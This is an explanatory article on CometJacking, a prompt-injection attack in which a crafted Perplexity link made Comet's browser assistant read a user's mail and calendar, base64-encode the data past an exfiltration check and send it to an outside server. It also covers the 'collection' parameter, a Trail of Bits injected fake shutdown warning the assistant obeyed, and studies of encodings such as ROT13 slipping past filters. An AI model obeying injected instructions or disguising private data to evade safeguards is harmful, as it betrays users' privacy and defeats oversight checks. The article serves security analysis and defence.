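# CometJacking: how a crafted link made Perplexity's Comet browser leak email and calendar data

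## Comet, its assistant and the attack in outline

CometJacking is an attack on Comet, the web browser of the American AI company Perplexity. LayerX, which sells browser security, published the attack in October 2025. It began with a link that had instructions in its URL. When a user opened the link, Comet's AI assistant followed the instructions to read data from the user's email and calendar, encode it and send it to an outside server. The user did not have to reveal a password. LayerX acted as the attacker in the published demonstrations.

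Comet is an agentic browser, meaning it has a built-in AI assistant that can act for the user, for example by reading mail or filling in forms. The attack relied on abilities that Perplexity had deliberately given the assistant.

### What the assistant can do

Perplexity started with an AI search engine that answers questions with a written summary of what it finds on the web, and Comet uses that engine for its searches. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* (2025), the company released the browser on 9 July 2025 to subscribers of its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list, then made it free to everyone on 2 October. Perplexity said millions had joined the list by then. LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity in August, while Comet was still on limited release, and published its post two days after the browser became free, when the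 number of people such a link could reach was growing.

Comet is a browser built on Chromium, the open-source software that also underlies Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and it displays pages much as they do. Its novel feature is an assistant in a sidebar beside the page. Users can ask the assistant questions, have it summarise text or tell it to carry out tasks. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025) gives sending an email, looking up directions and buying a product as examples of such tasks.

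The security firm Trail of Bits, which Perplexity hired to test Comet before launch, has given the most detailed outside description of what the assistant can reach. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the assistant can see the content of the page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. It does this through tools, which are functions that the AI model can call. One tool fetches the content of a web address, and others control the browser or search the history. Trail of Bits mapped the system as two zones: the user's machine, which holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files by which a website recognises a logged-in user), and Perplexity's servers, where the conversations with the assistant run. The tools carry data between the two.

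Because the browser holds the user's login cookies, an assistant that opens Gmail where the user has logged in can get into the mailbox without the password. Conventional browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading data that belongs to another. An assistant acting for the user can get around this by reading a page on one site and then going to another, as the user can. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) cites analyses by security vendors which found that AI browsers bypass the policy in this way. The exposure is larger at work, where the assistant can also read and act on content in company systems and internal portals, as *Perplexity Comet*, a United Nations University note on the browser, points out.

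How closely does the user supervise all this? Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 AI agents from public information and placed them on a scale of autonomy defined by what is left for the user to do. At the bottom the user operates the system; at level 4 the user only approves its decisions and at level 5 only observes. The index's entry on the browser, AI Agent Index's *Comet*, puts it at level 4 or 5. The annotators could not settle which, because they had never met a case in which the assistant asked for approval. The user does get a running record of its actions in the sidebar, and can stop it at any time. (Perplexity has since changed who gets these functions: Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported that the company had put control of the browser behind paid credits.)

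### Connectors and memory

Besides the open page and the logged-in browser, the assistant has two further sources of private data, and CometJacking aimed at both.

A connector links the assistant to an outside account such as Gmail or Google Calendar, and the user authorises it in advance. In a tutorial from the month of Comet's launch, Cintas (2025) told readers how to connect their mail and calendar under "Connectors" in the settings menu so that the assistant could summarise messages, manage events and research the companies they were about to meet. The permission lasts until the user withdraws it and is not limited to the task for which the user granted it.

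Memory is what the assistant has stored about the user and earlier work, available to later conversations. Perplexity has published few details of how it works, and the best descriptions were written after the attack. Mane (2026), in *How Perplexity memory works*, reports that as of October 2026 memory drew on saved preferences, interests and personal details, and on the user's past searches, and that users could switch off either part. Gispan (2025), in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, the LayerX post that disclosed the attack, counts credentials and passwords among the things memory holds. However, his demonstrations took email and calendar data and show no stolen password, so the post does not establish that memory holds passwords or credentials.

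Memory and connectors can overlap. If the assistant reads a message through the Gmail connector and helps write the reply, the text of that reply may afterwards be available from memory as well as from the mailbox. Gispan gives the examples of an email the assistant has helped compose and an appointment it has scheduled.

### Prompt injection

The method behind CometJacking is prompt injection: getting an AI system to follow an attacker's text as if it were the user's instruction. (A prompt is the text that someone gives to an AI model to tell it what to do.)

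The attack works because a language model has no separate channel for commands. The software around the model assembles a single input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever material the task calls for, such as the text of a web page, an email or an entry from memory. The model generates its answer or next action from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts to show where each came from, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and a sentence in an email that reads like an order has the same form as an order from the user.

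*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) shows how Browser Use, a project for building AI agents that operate a browser, arranged its prompt. The standing instructions came first, followed by details such as the open tabs, the current address and the time, and finally the web page's code, which an attacker could have written. The instructions contained no warning about commands in the page. Placing the code last increased the risk, since language models tend to attend most to the beginning and end of a prompt. Comet is closed-source and Perplexity may well arrange its prompts differently, but any assistant that works on web pages has to include outside text in its model's input.

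Experts differ on how absolute the weakness is. The security specialist Bruce Schneier holds that current systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data". His *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) cites CometJacking as a reason not to use AI as a personal assistant yet. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects injections, makes the weaker claim that a model given conflicting instructions cannot always tell which come from untrusted content.

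In an audit of Comet, testers at Trail of Bits wrote a web page with a fake system warning that threatened to shut the assistant down if it performed badly. The assistant obeyed the warning and sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. The testers then noticed spelling mistakes in the warning and corrected them, after which the assistant identified it as fraudulent and ignored it. The model therefore had some ability to recognise a forged instruction, but whether this protected the user depended on a few typing errors, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

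### Text in a page and text in a link

Most of the early attacks on Comet used a method that researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into a web page and waits for a user to ask the assistant about it. All of the exploits in the Trail of Bits audit started with a request to summarise a page that the testers controlled. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, a rival browser company that was developing its own assistant, reported the same weakness. The instructions can be invisible to a human reader. Brave's researchers hid them in white text on a white background and in comments in the page's code. The attacker also doesn't need to own the website. *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a demonstration in which the command was in a post on the discussion site Reddit.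 A Comet user who asked for a summary of the page could lose control of their Perplexity account.

In CometJacking, the attacker's instructions are in the link. A Perplexity web address can open a conversation with the assistant with a question already filled in, and LayerX put its instructions where the question would go. The page that opens can be free of malicious text. The user does not have to ask for a summary or anything else, because the link supplies the request.

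When the assistant reads a web page, Comet has fetched the text from outside and could in principle mark it as foreign before passing it to the model. Text from a crafted link instead arrives through the route Perplexity built for the user's own questions. *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the browser takes the malicious prompt for an instruction from the user. If so, even a model that had learned to distrust all web page text might still have complied, because the software presented the attacker's words as the user's.

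### The attack in five steps

Gispan divides the attack into five steps. First, the user opens a link that the attacker has sent by email or placed on a web page. Second, the link carries a hidden command in its query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. Third, the assistant carries out the command and gathers private data from memory and connectors. Fourth, the assistant follows the command's instruction to write the data in base64, a standard, keyless way to write any data using 64 printable characters. This step is meant to get past Perplexity's check for exfiltration (the removal of private data to a place the attacker controls), which inspected outgoing content and blocked it if it looked sensitive. Fifth, the assistant sends the encoded data to the attacker's server.

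### LayerX and the published record

LayerX was an Israeli company whose product adds monitoring and controls to the browsers that a firm's employees already use, so that the security team can see what they type into AI tools or upload to them. The American internet company Akamai announced on 14 May 2026 that it had agreed to buy LayerX for about US$205 million (Akamai, 2026), and on 2 July that it had completed the purchase. The May announcement lists Comet among the browsers the product works with. LayerX therefore had something to sell to readers worried by its findings, and its post ends by advising security leaders to start evaluating protection against malicious prompts. This is a reason to discount the post's more dramatic language, such as the claim of a fundamental shift in browser security, but it does not make the technical account false.

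Aviad Gispan's post is now on Akamai's website, with its original date of 4 October 2025 and a notice about the acquisition. Almost all public information about how the attack worked comes from this post. LayerX describes two demonstrations. In one, a link made the assistant copy all messages from a connected email account and send them to LayerX's server. In the other, a link made it do the same with calendar invitations. LayerX does not state in the post which version of Comet it tested, how many attempts it made or how many failed.

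The rest of the record is press coverage, which adds less independent evidence than the number of articles might suggest. The news report that Schneier quotes attributes its technical details to LayerX's researchers. Perrigo, writing in TIME three days after the post, added a statement from Perplexity. The company had at first found no security impact in LayerX's report, but it told him that it had later identified the issue by itself and patched it. Perplexity thus admitted that there was something to patch, though it had the least reason of any party to do so, but it did not confirm any of the five steps in particular.

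## How a link became an instruction to read private data

A web address identifies a page and can also carry data to the program that produces the page. CometJacking used a link to carry data in the same way that ordinary, harmless Perplexity links do.

### The parts of a link

Suppose someone wants to know the weather in Oslo. This address puts the question to Perplexity:

`www.perplexity.ai/search?q=What%20is%20the%20weather%20in%20Oslo%3F`

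| Part | In this address | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | `www.perplexity.ai` | Identifies the server that the browser contacts |
| Path | `/search` | Selects a page or program on that server |
| Query string | Everything after the question mark | Passes data to that program |
| Parameter name | `q` | Labels one piece of the data |
| Parameter value | `What%20is%20...%3F` | The piece of data itself |

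The percent signs are there because some characters have a structural role in an address and others, such as spaces, aren't allowed. A question mark begins the query string, and an ampersand separates parameters. Percent-encoding replaces each of these characters with a percent sign and its two-digit hexadecimal code, so `%20` is a space and `%3F` is a question mark. The server decodes them to recover the original question. Percent-encoding isn't meant to hide anything, but it makes a long paragraph tiresome to read.

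Perplexity uses the decoded text as the first message of a new conversation. The syntax allows that text to be long, and to be a list of instructions instead of a question.

When a user opens a link, the browser normally sends the cookies it holds for that host. If the user is signed in to Perplexity, the conversation opens in their account, with its memory and connectors. A link containing a question about tomorrow's appointments has the same form as one containing a question about the weather, but answering the appointments question uses the account's memory or connectors. The link needs no information about the person who opens it, so an attacker can send the same link to a thousand people, and each recipient's browser will supply the right account.

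A site that receives a prompt through a link can put it in the text box and wait for the user to press enter, or it can run the prompt immediately, which is known as auto-submit. Perplexity may not always have auto-submitted prompts. Mozilla lists a Firefox add-on from another developer that tries to paste and submit any query it finds in a Perplexity address. The add-on would have little purpose if every Perplexity link ran its prompt automatically. In LayerX's account of Comet, the attack begins as soon as the user clicks the link.

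### Why assistants accept prompts from links

A prefilled-prompt link carries a prompt for an AI assistant in its query string. Microsoft (2026) found that most major assistants accept these links, and this is not due to carelessness.

The practice comes from search engines. Google's *Set default search engine and site search shortcuts* explains how to add a search engine to Chrome by pasting in the address of its results page, with `%s` in place of the query. When the user later types something in the address bar, Chrome replaces `%s` with their words and opens the resulting address. A company that wants people to use its assistant from the address bar has to accept prompts inside a web address.

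Perplexity offers a Chrome extension that makes its service the default search engine, and the extension has 200,000 users, according to its store listing. In July 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that every query a new Comet user typed in the address bar would go to Perplexity, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity AI CEO Aravind Srinivas Says 'Default Search on Comet Browser Is Perplexity'* (2025). Since Comet shares Chrome's foundations, its address bar presumably builds the same kind of link as Chrome's.

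Kipp, in *Your URL is a defacto API*, describes a shortcut that opens a Google search for text he has highlighted. He found that Perplexity also accepted queries in its address, and wrote a small program that let him type a question without first opening the site, just by constructing a link. He also found that one parameter in the link set where Perplexity should look for information, and another switched on a mode with more powerful models. Website owners use prefilled-prompt links too, for "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a request to summarise the page.

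Jeloudev (2025), in *Copilot Web App*, complained to Microsoft that its Copilot assistant had stopped putting the query from a link into the chat box, so starting a conversation took an extra click. He called this a regression, meaning something that an update has broken. The extra click would give a user who had just opened an attacker's link a chance to notice the prompt before it ran.

Perplexity's difficulty was that an address doesn't show who wrote it. A question the user types in the address bar and the same words in an attacker's email link can produce identical addresses.

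### The `collection` parameter

A prompt about the user's private affairs does not guarantee that the assistant will look in private places for the answer. According to Perplexity's *Memory*, a help page, the service consults memory and earlier searches depending on the question and on whether they are likely to improve the answer. (This is from a copy stored in June 2026, on a host that may not be Perplexity's own, so it is only a guide to how things worked in 2025.)

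LayerX found that a parameter named `collection` could override the service's choice between reading from memory and searching the web. Whenever the researchers gave it a value that Perplexity did not recognise, the assistant read from memory instead of performing a live web search.

LayerX does not explain what Perplexity had intended the parameter for, but the name may come from Collections, an earlier Perplexity feature. Collections let users group their conversations by topic or project and share them with collaborators, according to Maginative's *Perplexity Launches "Collections" to Organize and Share Your AI Research Threads*. Users could also give a collection a standing prompt, which Perplexity applied to every query made there, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity redefines collections with Spaces, allowing default model settings*. TestingCatalog's *Redesigned Spaces and Purchases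 coming soon to Perplexity users* calls Spaces a revamped version of Collections. Perplexity's announcement, which Gilbane (2024) reproduced in October 2024, introduced Spaces as hubs where teams could organise research. From this history, it seems most likely that `collection` told Perplexity in which Space to open a new conversation, and that the programmers kept the old name. Perplexity's help article, *What are Spaces?* (Gomez), does not mention the parameter.

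The reason an unknown value would lead to memory can also only be inferred. Gomez explains that each Space has its own sources. By default it searches the files the user has uploaded and the web domains the user has listed, and the user can turn the public web off. If Perplexity's software received the name of a Space that did not exist, it may have switched to the rules for Spaces and then found no files, no domains and no instruction to search the web. Memory, which belongs to the account and not to any one Space, would have been the only source left.

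A weakness of this explanation is that Gomez writes that a Space with web search off and no files leaves the model to answer from its built-in knowledge, and doesn't mention memory. But memory was newer than Spaces. Toolkitly's *Perplexity AI Insights*, a list of product updates, dates the start of memory's gradual release to 6 June 2025, about eight months after Spaces and less than three months before LayerX's report. Perplexity could have added memory to the available sources without considering what would happen when a Space was missing. The failed lookup could also have switched off web search by accident, and only Perplexity's server code would show what happened.

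An attacker would not normally know the identifier of a victim's Space, but any unrecognised value would work, so the attacker could make one up and use it against everyone. The link would have failed if the software had rejected the unknown value. If the software had ignored it, the assistant might have gone to the web as usual, or the wording of the prompt might still have sent it to the user's mail. LayerX reports no trial without the `collection` parameter, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success was due to the parameter and how much to the prompt.

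### Where the instruction sat in the link

Several news reports describe the link differently. The Hacker News wrote that the malicious instruction was added "using the 'collection' parameter", and the report quoted by Schneier uses nearly the same phrase. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of "CometJacking" Vulnerability in Perplexity's AI Browser* also says that attackers hide commands in that parameter. ThaiCERT cites The Hacker News as its source, so these are not three separate confirmations.

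LayerX itself describes the prompt and the `collection` parameter as serving different purposes. Perplexity lets anyone start a conversation by adding a query to the URL, and that query contains the prompt. The parameter determines where the assistant looks for the answer. CyberInsider's account is closer to this description. It reports that Comet parsed the query string as a prompt and that certain parameters directed it to stored data.

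LayerX's version is more convincing. If any unrecognised value of `collection` has the same effect, even random letters would work. Perplexity also already had a parameter for prompts, the `q` in the weather example. The journalists probably merged two neighbouring sentences of the post. A prompt in `collection` might have worked too, because a paragraph of instructions is not the name of a Space, and LayerX says only that Comet treated "portions" of the query string as instructions. The text of the post contains no complete link to check this against. The distinction matters for filtering such links, because a filter that examined only `collection` could find a meaningless string there and miss the prompt in another parameter.

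### Page data and user memory

According to LayerX, Perplexity strictly separated page data from user memory, which held the sensitive material. Routine tasks, such as summarising a page or drafting a message, worked only on page data. This separation should have limited what an injected prompt could reach. LayerX cites no Perplexity document for it and does not say how it learned of it.

Having the software block access to memory during summarising tasks is a good idea. If a user asks for a summary of a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, the model may well follow them, but it can't leak anything from memory because it has no access to it.

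Comet needs a way to determine which requests may use memory. A user's own questions must qualify, because memory is there to help answer questions about the user's earlier work. Perplexity's software seems to have classified text by how it arrived, treating text from a page as page data and text from the prompt as the user's question. LayerX's instructions arrived through the prompt, so they had the access that Perplexity meant for the user. The `collection` parameter then made Comet look in memory first. Michelle Levy, LayerX's head of security research, told The Hacker News that AI browsers need security designed into prompts and memory access as well as page content.

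The separation may not have been "strict". The earlier web-page attacks by Trail of Bits and Brave had both led the assistant far beyond the page it was asked to summarise. Brave's report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says Comet passed part of a page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. None of this quite contradicts LayerX, since a mailbox is separate from memory and Perplexity may have tightened its controls by late August. But a barrier around memory was of limited use if the assistant could still open the mailbox.

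LayerX's account leaves unclear how an attacker could steal drafts from memory if drafting a message used only page data. Perplexity's help page explains that the assistant can also use past questions and answers in later conversations, so a reply written using only the open page was probably saved to that history. Restricting what the drafting task could read did not stop the draft from being stored.

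According to the June 2026 copy of the same page, Perplexity had not made memory available to organisations on its enterprise plan and kept it off in incognito mode. If that was also true in 2025, an attack on memory would have failed against a company's official accounts, though an attack on their connectors might have succeeded. LayerX's warnings about businesses do not make this distinction. Employees who used personal accounts for work would not have had this protection.

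### The published prompt and the two demonstrations

LayerX published one example of a prompt an attacker might write. It contains instructions for the assistant to summarise emails, calendar entries, contact information and similar data that it "helped create", convert the summary to base64, and run Python code that sends the result to the attacker's server.

LayerX's prompt is strikingly plain. It offers no pretext, and it didn't need one if the assistant took it for the user's own request. By contrast, the fake warning that Trail of Bits put in a web page had to persuade the assistant that it came from someone with authority. The first part of LayerX's prompt is also close to what Perplexity invites users to ask. In *Connecting Perplexity with Gmail and Google Calendar*, another help article copied in June 2026, Morales suggests asking for a summary of yesterday's emails or for biographies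 of the people one is meeting this week. A model could hardly treat a request to summarise mail as a sign of an attack, but the order to encode the summary and send it to a stranger is suspicious.

LayerX says it developed several working attacks, but its post describes only the two that took all the messages in a connected email account and all the calendar invites. Calendar invites show who meets whom and about what, so an outsider with enough of them can work out much of a company's internal structure.

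The sample prompt covers only what the assistant helped to create, such as three emails that someone used Comet to rewrite. It would not have copied "all messages", as the email demonstration reportedly did, because that includes everything the person has ever received. CyberInsider reports that a click made the browser summarise the user's emails and post the encoded summary, which is less than copying them. LayerX may have used a different prompt for the demonstration, or "copy all messages" may be a loose description of a summary. The post does not include the prompts used in the demonstrations.

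The connector's permissions would not have stopped the larger theft. According to Morales, it requires permission to read, compose and send mail, to view and edit events on all the user's calendars, and to download the user's contacts and the directory of the user's organisation. The volume of mail is a more serious obstacle, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and many people's mailboxes exceed that limit many times over. To copy such a mailbox, the assistant would have had to fetch messages in batches until it had them all. This problem would not arise in a test account with twenty messages, but LayerX does not say how many its test account held. Morales also says the connector can query only one primary calendar. If that was already true in 2025, "all" invites meant only those on that calendar.

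The claim that a link could make the assistant leak some private email is better supported than the claim that it could leak an entire mailbox, though even a partial leak would be bad enough for most victims.

LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, told Security Boulevard (*Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity*, 2025) that criminals could in theory put malicious prompts in a web page or a comment section and reach data in any application connected to Comet. LayerX adds that a hijacked assistant could send emails in the user's name or search company drives. These are reasonable extrapolations from what the assistant is permitted to do, but LayerX's post describes no test of them.

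Without a success rate or a number of trials, it is hard to tell how reliably even the demonstrated attacks work. This would matter less for a conventional software flaw, because the same input usually produces the same result. A language model can carry out a prompt once and refuse it the next time, and a video or log of one success looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. One success proves that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show what share of people who clicked the link would have lost data.

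LayerX also doesn't name the model that Comet was running. Models differ in how readily they follow suspicious instructions, and TestingCatalog describes users switching between models in the settings. The AI Agent Index, which examined Comet separately, has "unsure" under model specifications. LayerX doesn't give the Comet version either, but that might have helped less than expected, because conversations with the assistant run on Perplexity's servers. The company could change how those servers treated a prompt or an unknown `collection` value without releasing a new version of the browser. Anyone who failed to reproduce the result a few weeks later would not know whether LayerX had exaggerated or Perplexity had changed something.

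### Comparison with cross-site request forgery

CometJacking resembles, in outline, cross-site request forgery, an attack web developers have long known. Suppose a bank's website makes a transfer whenever it receives a request for an address with the recipient and amount as parameters. A customer signs in to the bank and then, in another tab, visits a page the attacker controls. That page makes the browser request the bank's transfer address with the attacker as the recipient. If the browser attaches the bank's cookies to this request, as browsers long did by default, the bank recognizes the customer's session and makes the transfer without checking whether the customer wanted it. The attacker never learns the customer's password.

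Perplexity's software made a similar mistake. It took the user's genuine session as evidence that the text in the link also came from the user, when an attacker had written it.

A forged request can only trigger a function that the site's programmers have written, using values the attacker supplies. The bank's transfer address, for example, can only transfer money. Perplexity's search link accepted free text and passed it to an assistant that could work out the necessary steps itself, so one parameter gave the attacker access to everything the assistant could do in that conversation.

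The two attacks also differ in what the attacker gets back. In the older attack, the bank's reply goes to the customer's browser, and the same-origin policy prevents the attacker's page from reading it. Attackers therefore use forged requests mainly to change things, such as a password or a delivery address, and seldom to steal information. In CometJacking, the attacker used the prompt to order the assistant to send the data out, and so did not need to read the reply in the victim's browser.

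The standard defenses against forged requests work poorly here. A bank can put a secret random token in its transfer form and refuse any request without it. Because an attacker cannot guess the token, the forged request fails. But prefilled-prompt links are meant to come from outside Perplexity. Kipp's program and a newspaper's "Summarize with AI" button cannot know a secret that Perplexity has issued to one user's session, so requiring it would block them along with the attack.

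Another remedy relies on the web's long-standing convention that following a link should only fetch information and never change anything. Developers put transfers and deletions behind a different type of request, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form. By default, Chromium-based browsers withhold a site's cookies from most requests that other sites trigger, but they still send them when the user clicks a link to the site, because opening a page should be harmless. A search query is normally harmless too, so Perplexity's search link fitted the convention well enough while Perplexity only answered questions from the web. The link stopped fitting the convention once it could start an assistant that had access to a mailbox and could send data elsewhere.

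## How base64 encoding got the data past Perplexity's checks

In its prompt, LayerX told Comet's assistant to convert the user's mail or calendar entries to base64 after gathering them, so that they would get past Perplexity's exfiltration check. Base64 is a public encoding that email programs have long used to send attachments through a mail system that originally carried only text.

### Three bytes become four characters

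A computer stores text as bytes, each made of eight bits (ones and zeros). A byte can take 256 values, many of which have no printable character. Base64 rewrites the bytes using 64 characters that almost any system will pass on intact: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash.

Six bits have 64 combinations, so one base64 character can stand for six bits. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six and looks up each group in a fixed table. In that table, A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, the plus sign for 62 and the slash for 63.

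Take the word PIN. Each letter has a standard numeric code, which fills one byte:

| Letter | P | I | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 80 | 73 | 78 |
| Eight bits | 01010000 | 01001001 | 01001110 |

In a row, the bits read `010100000100100101001110`. The encoder cuts them again, every six bits:

| Six bits | 010100 | 000100 | 100101 | 001110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 20 | 4 | 37 | 14 |
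| Character | U | E | l | O |

Base64 turns PIN into `UElO`, where the third character is a lowercase L. It splits each letter's bits across two neighbouring characters, so no single character of the result corresponds to a letter of the original.

If the number of bytes isn't a multiple of three, the encoder fills the last group with zeros and adds one or two equals signs to make up four characters. For example, PI becomes `UEk=`. A text of *n* bytes therefore produces 4⌈*n*/3⌉ characters, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 3,000-byte email becomes 4,000 characters, and this one-third increase doesn't prevent an attacker from stealing it.

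Unlike encryption, base64 uses no secret key, so anyone who sees `UElO` can use the same public table in reverse and get PIN. The attacker didn't have to agree on anything with the assistant beforehand. Base64 hides data only from software that doesn't decode it, and a security analyst who came across the encoded text could have read it as easily as the attacker.

### Why a search for sensitive content finds nothing

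Perplexity has not published how its checks worked, so the following example is only illustrative. Suppose an exfiltration check searches outgoing text for things that look private, such as email addresses, names from the user's contacts and the word "password". An invented calendar entry might read:

`Merger call: ana@example.com, 10 May`

The check would find the address at once. In base64 the same entry is:

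`TWVyZ2VyIGNhbGw6IGFuYUBleGFtcGxlLmNvbSwgMTAgTWF5`

A pattern for email addresses needs an @ sign, and the base64 alphabet doesn't have one. A search for "Merger" or "ana" also fails.

Programmers could add the encoded forms of sensitive words to the search list, but a word's encoded form depends on where it falls in the three-byte groups. PIN becomes `UElO` at the start of a group, but with one space in front of it the encoder produces `IFBJTg==`, which doesn't contain `UElO`. Each word would therefore need three entries. That is manageable for "password", but it doesn't help with an address that the check has never seen and can only recognise by its format.

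*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of how weaknesses pass from one stage of an AI system to the next, attributes the problem to filters that check only the surface of the text, before it is decoded. Its tests sent encoded instructions into a model. In CometJacking, the encoded text was instead sent out, and the attacker's server decoded it after the last point where Perplexity could have checked it.

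### What "blocked" meant

LayerX reports that Perplexity's safeguards blocked sensitive data sent directly but didn't stop the assistant from sending it in base64. LayerX's Levy told The Hacker News that "trivial obfuscation" was enough to bypass the checks. But LayerX's post doesn't describe the blocked attempt, including what data LayerX tried to send or whether an error message appeared.

The post's references to "exfiltration checks" suggest a filter in Perplexity's software, but the AI model itself may have declined to send private data in plain form and agreed once the task included a conversion. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) showed that models can behave this way in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They gave seven models standing instructions that contained confidential items, such as a secret key. They kept the 46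 sets of instructions that every model refused to reveal when asked directly, then asked for them in specific formats. Requests for base64 made the models leak at least part of the instructions in about 4% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Requests for YAML, a plain-text format for configuration files, did so in 50% to 96%.

YAML leaves the words readable, so it would have been useless against a filter that searched for them. Base64 gets past that kind of filter, but it was much worse at getting the models to comply. If Perplexity's only safeguard was the model's tendency to refuse, an attacker could have chosen a better format than base64. LayerX's use of base64 is therefore somewhat more consistent with a content filter, though it may just have been the first thing the researchers tried.

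### The exit through Python

LayerX's sample prompt tells the assistant to execute "the following Python" (a programming language that many AI assistants can write and run), but follows this with an English sentence instead of code, so the assistant had to write the program itself. The program had to send the base64 text to the attacker's server in the body of a POST request, the type that browsers use for forms. The body is separate from the web address, so it can hold far more text than the address, and a log that records only addresses will not show it.

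The prompt doesn't specify whether the model or the program should do the base64 encoding. The program would be more reliable for a long email, since Python has a built-in function for base64 and a language model can make mistakes when encoding thousands of characters. If the program did the encoding, it probably received the private text in readable form, so Perplexity could have found the text by inspecting the program before running it. If the model did the encoding, the program contained the text only as base64.

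LayerX doesn't say where the Python program ran. Its post describes data "leaving the browser", which suggests it ran on the user's computer, but this may be loose wording. LayerX's chief executive, Eshed, told Security Boulevard that AI browsers access data outside a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates code from everything else. He seems to have meant the data the browser can reach, not where the program ran.

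The code more likely ran on Perplexity's own servers or on rented ones. *How Perplexity implemented advanced data analysis for Pro users in 1 week* describes how Perplexity ran code for its search service. Tizkova, who wrote it, works for E2B, the company that supplied the sandboxes. At the start of each session, E2B creates a sandbox, which is a small virtual machine in the cloud, and the language model's code runs there, away from Perplexity's own systems. The first version went into production in August 2024, a year before LayerX's report, and Perplexity's chief technology officer, Denis Yarats, said the company was running millions of sandboxes a month. The article doesn't mention Comet, but Comet's conversations also ran on Perplexity's servers, and it would have been odd to build a second system for running Python on users' laptops.

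If the program ran in the cloud, only Perplexity and its supplier could have seen the POST request carrying the stolen data, because it went from one data centre to another. The user's computer would have exchanged encrypted traffic with Perplexity, as it does during any conversation with the assistant, and never contacted the attacker's server. Neither a company firewall nor software monitoring the laptop's outgoing connections would have had anything to flag.

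If the program ran on the user's machine, a company's network equipment could have detected a connection to an unfamiliar domain. A company that decrypts its employees' web traffic for inspection, as some do, could also have read the body of the request. Thefts that use the browser itself can be detected in the same ways. In one of the Trail of Bits tests, a forged user request sent the assistant to a second page, which got it to open Gmail, collect the emails and submit them to a web address that the testers controlled. The browser made that last connection, so it went through the user's network.

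A cloud sandbox could have sent the data only if it allowed connections to arbitrary addresses, and some sandboxes don't. Google Cloud offers sandboxes that block all outgoing connections by default, and according to NeuronFeed's *Perplexity launches Sandbox API for isolated AI agent code execution*, Perplexity's later sandbox product for developers also has no direct network access by default.

### Decoding before scanning

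A check that finds base64 in outgoing data, decodes it and searches the result would be easy to add, and it would probably have stopped the prompt that LayerX published. But a language model can disguise text in a great many ways, so an attacker could get past the check just by asking for a different one.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how well this repair works. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented secret and a web page to summarise. The page told the model to append the secret, in disguised form, to data it was sending out, and presented this as a routine integrity signature. The sending tool only recorded what the model tried to send, so nothing left the laboratory. They ran 20 trials for each disguise, first with no check, then with a check that searched for the exact secret, and then with one that removed separators and reversed the disguises they had anticipated.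 The table gives the share of trials in which the secret got out.

| Form of the secret | No check | Exact search | Decoding first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
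| Letters shifted by three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact search produced the pattern that LayerX found in Comet: it stopped all the plain secrets but none of the encoded ones. Decoding before searching stopped every disguise the researchers had planned for, but they had deliberately left out the last three in the table. One of these, ROT13, is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and it got through every time.

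The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of safety. GPT-4o could shift letters by three when asked directly, but it didn't do so in the attack. It failed to produce correct base32 (a relative of base64 with a smaller alphabet) in all ten attempts. An assistant that can run Python could use a Python function to produce base32. It could also encrypt the data with a key supplied by the attacker, and decoding would not reveal the encrypted data.

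Rahman and Kim's check also had an easier task than Perplexity's because it was given the exact secret in advance, whereas a check on someone's mailbox has to detect private information without having a copy of it. LayerX's prompt asked for a summary of the data, so even a filter with a copy of every email might have found no matching sentence after decoding the base64.

However, the experiment tested a bare model with one check added, and a finished product may have other protections. When the researchers used GPT-4o directly, several of their wordings made it leak the secret in up to 100% of trials. Similar attacks on the ChatGPT product, without the encodings, failed in all 48 valid trials, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

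Using several filters together does help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a 2024 competition in which contestants tried to extract secrets from two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The defences were instructions to the model, a Python filter and a second language model used as a filter. Together they cut the success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, but no combination of filters stopped every type of attack. In some successful attacks, contestants asked for the secret as a list of numeric character codes or separate letters.

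### Looking for signs of encoding

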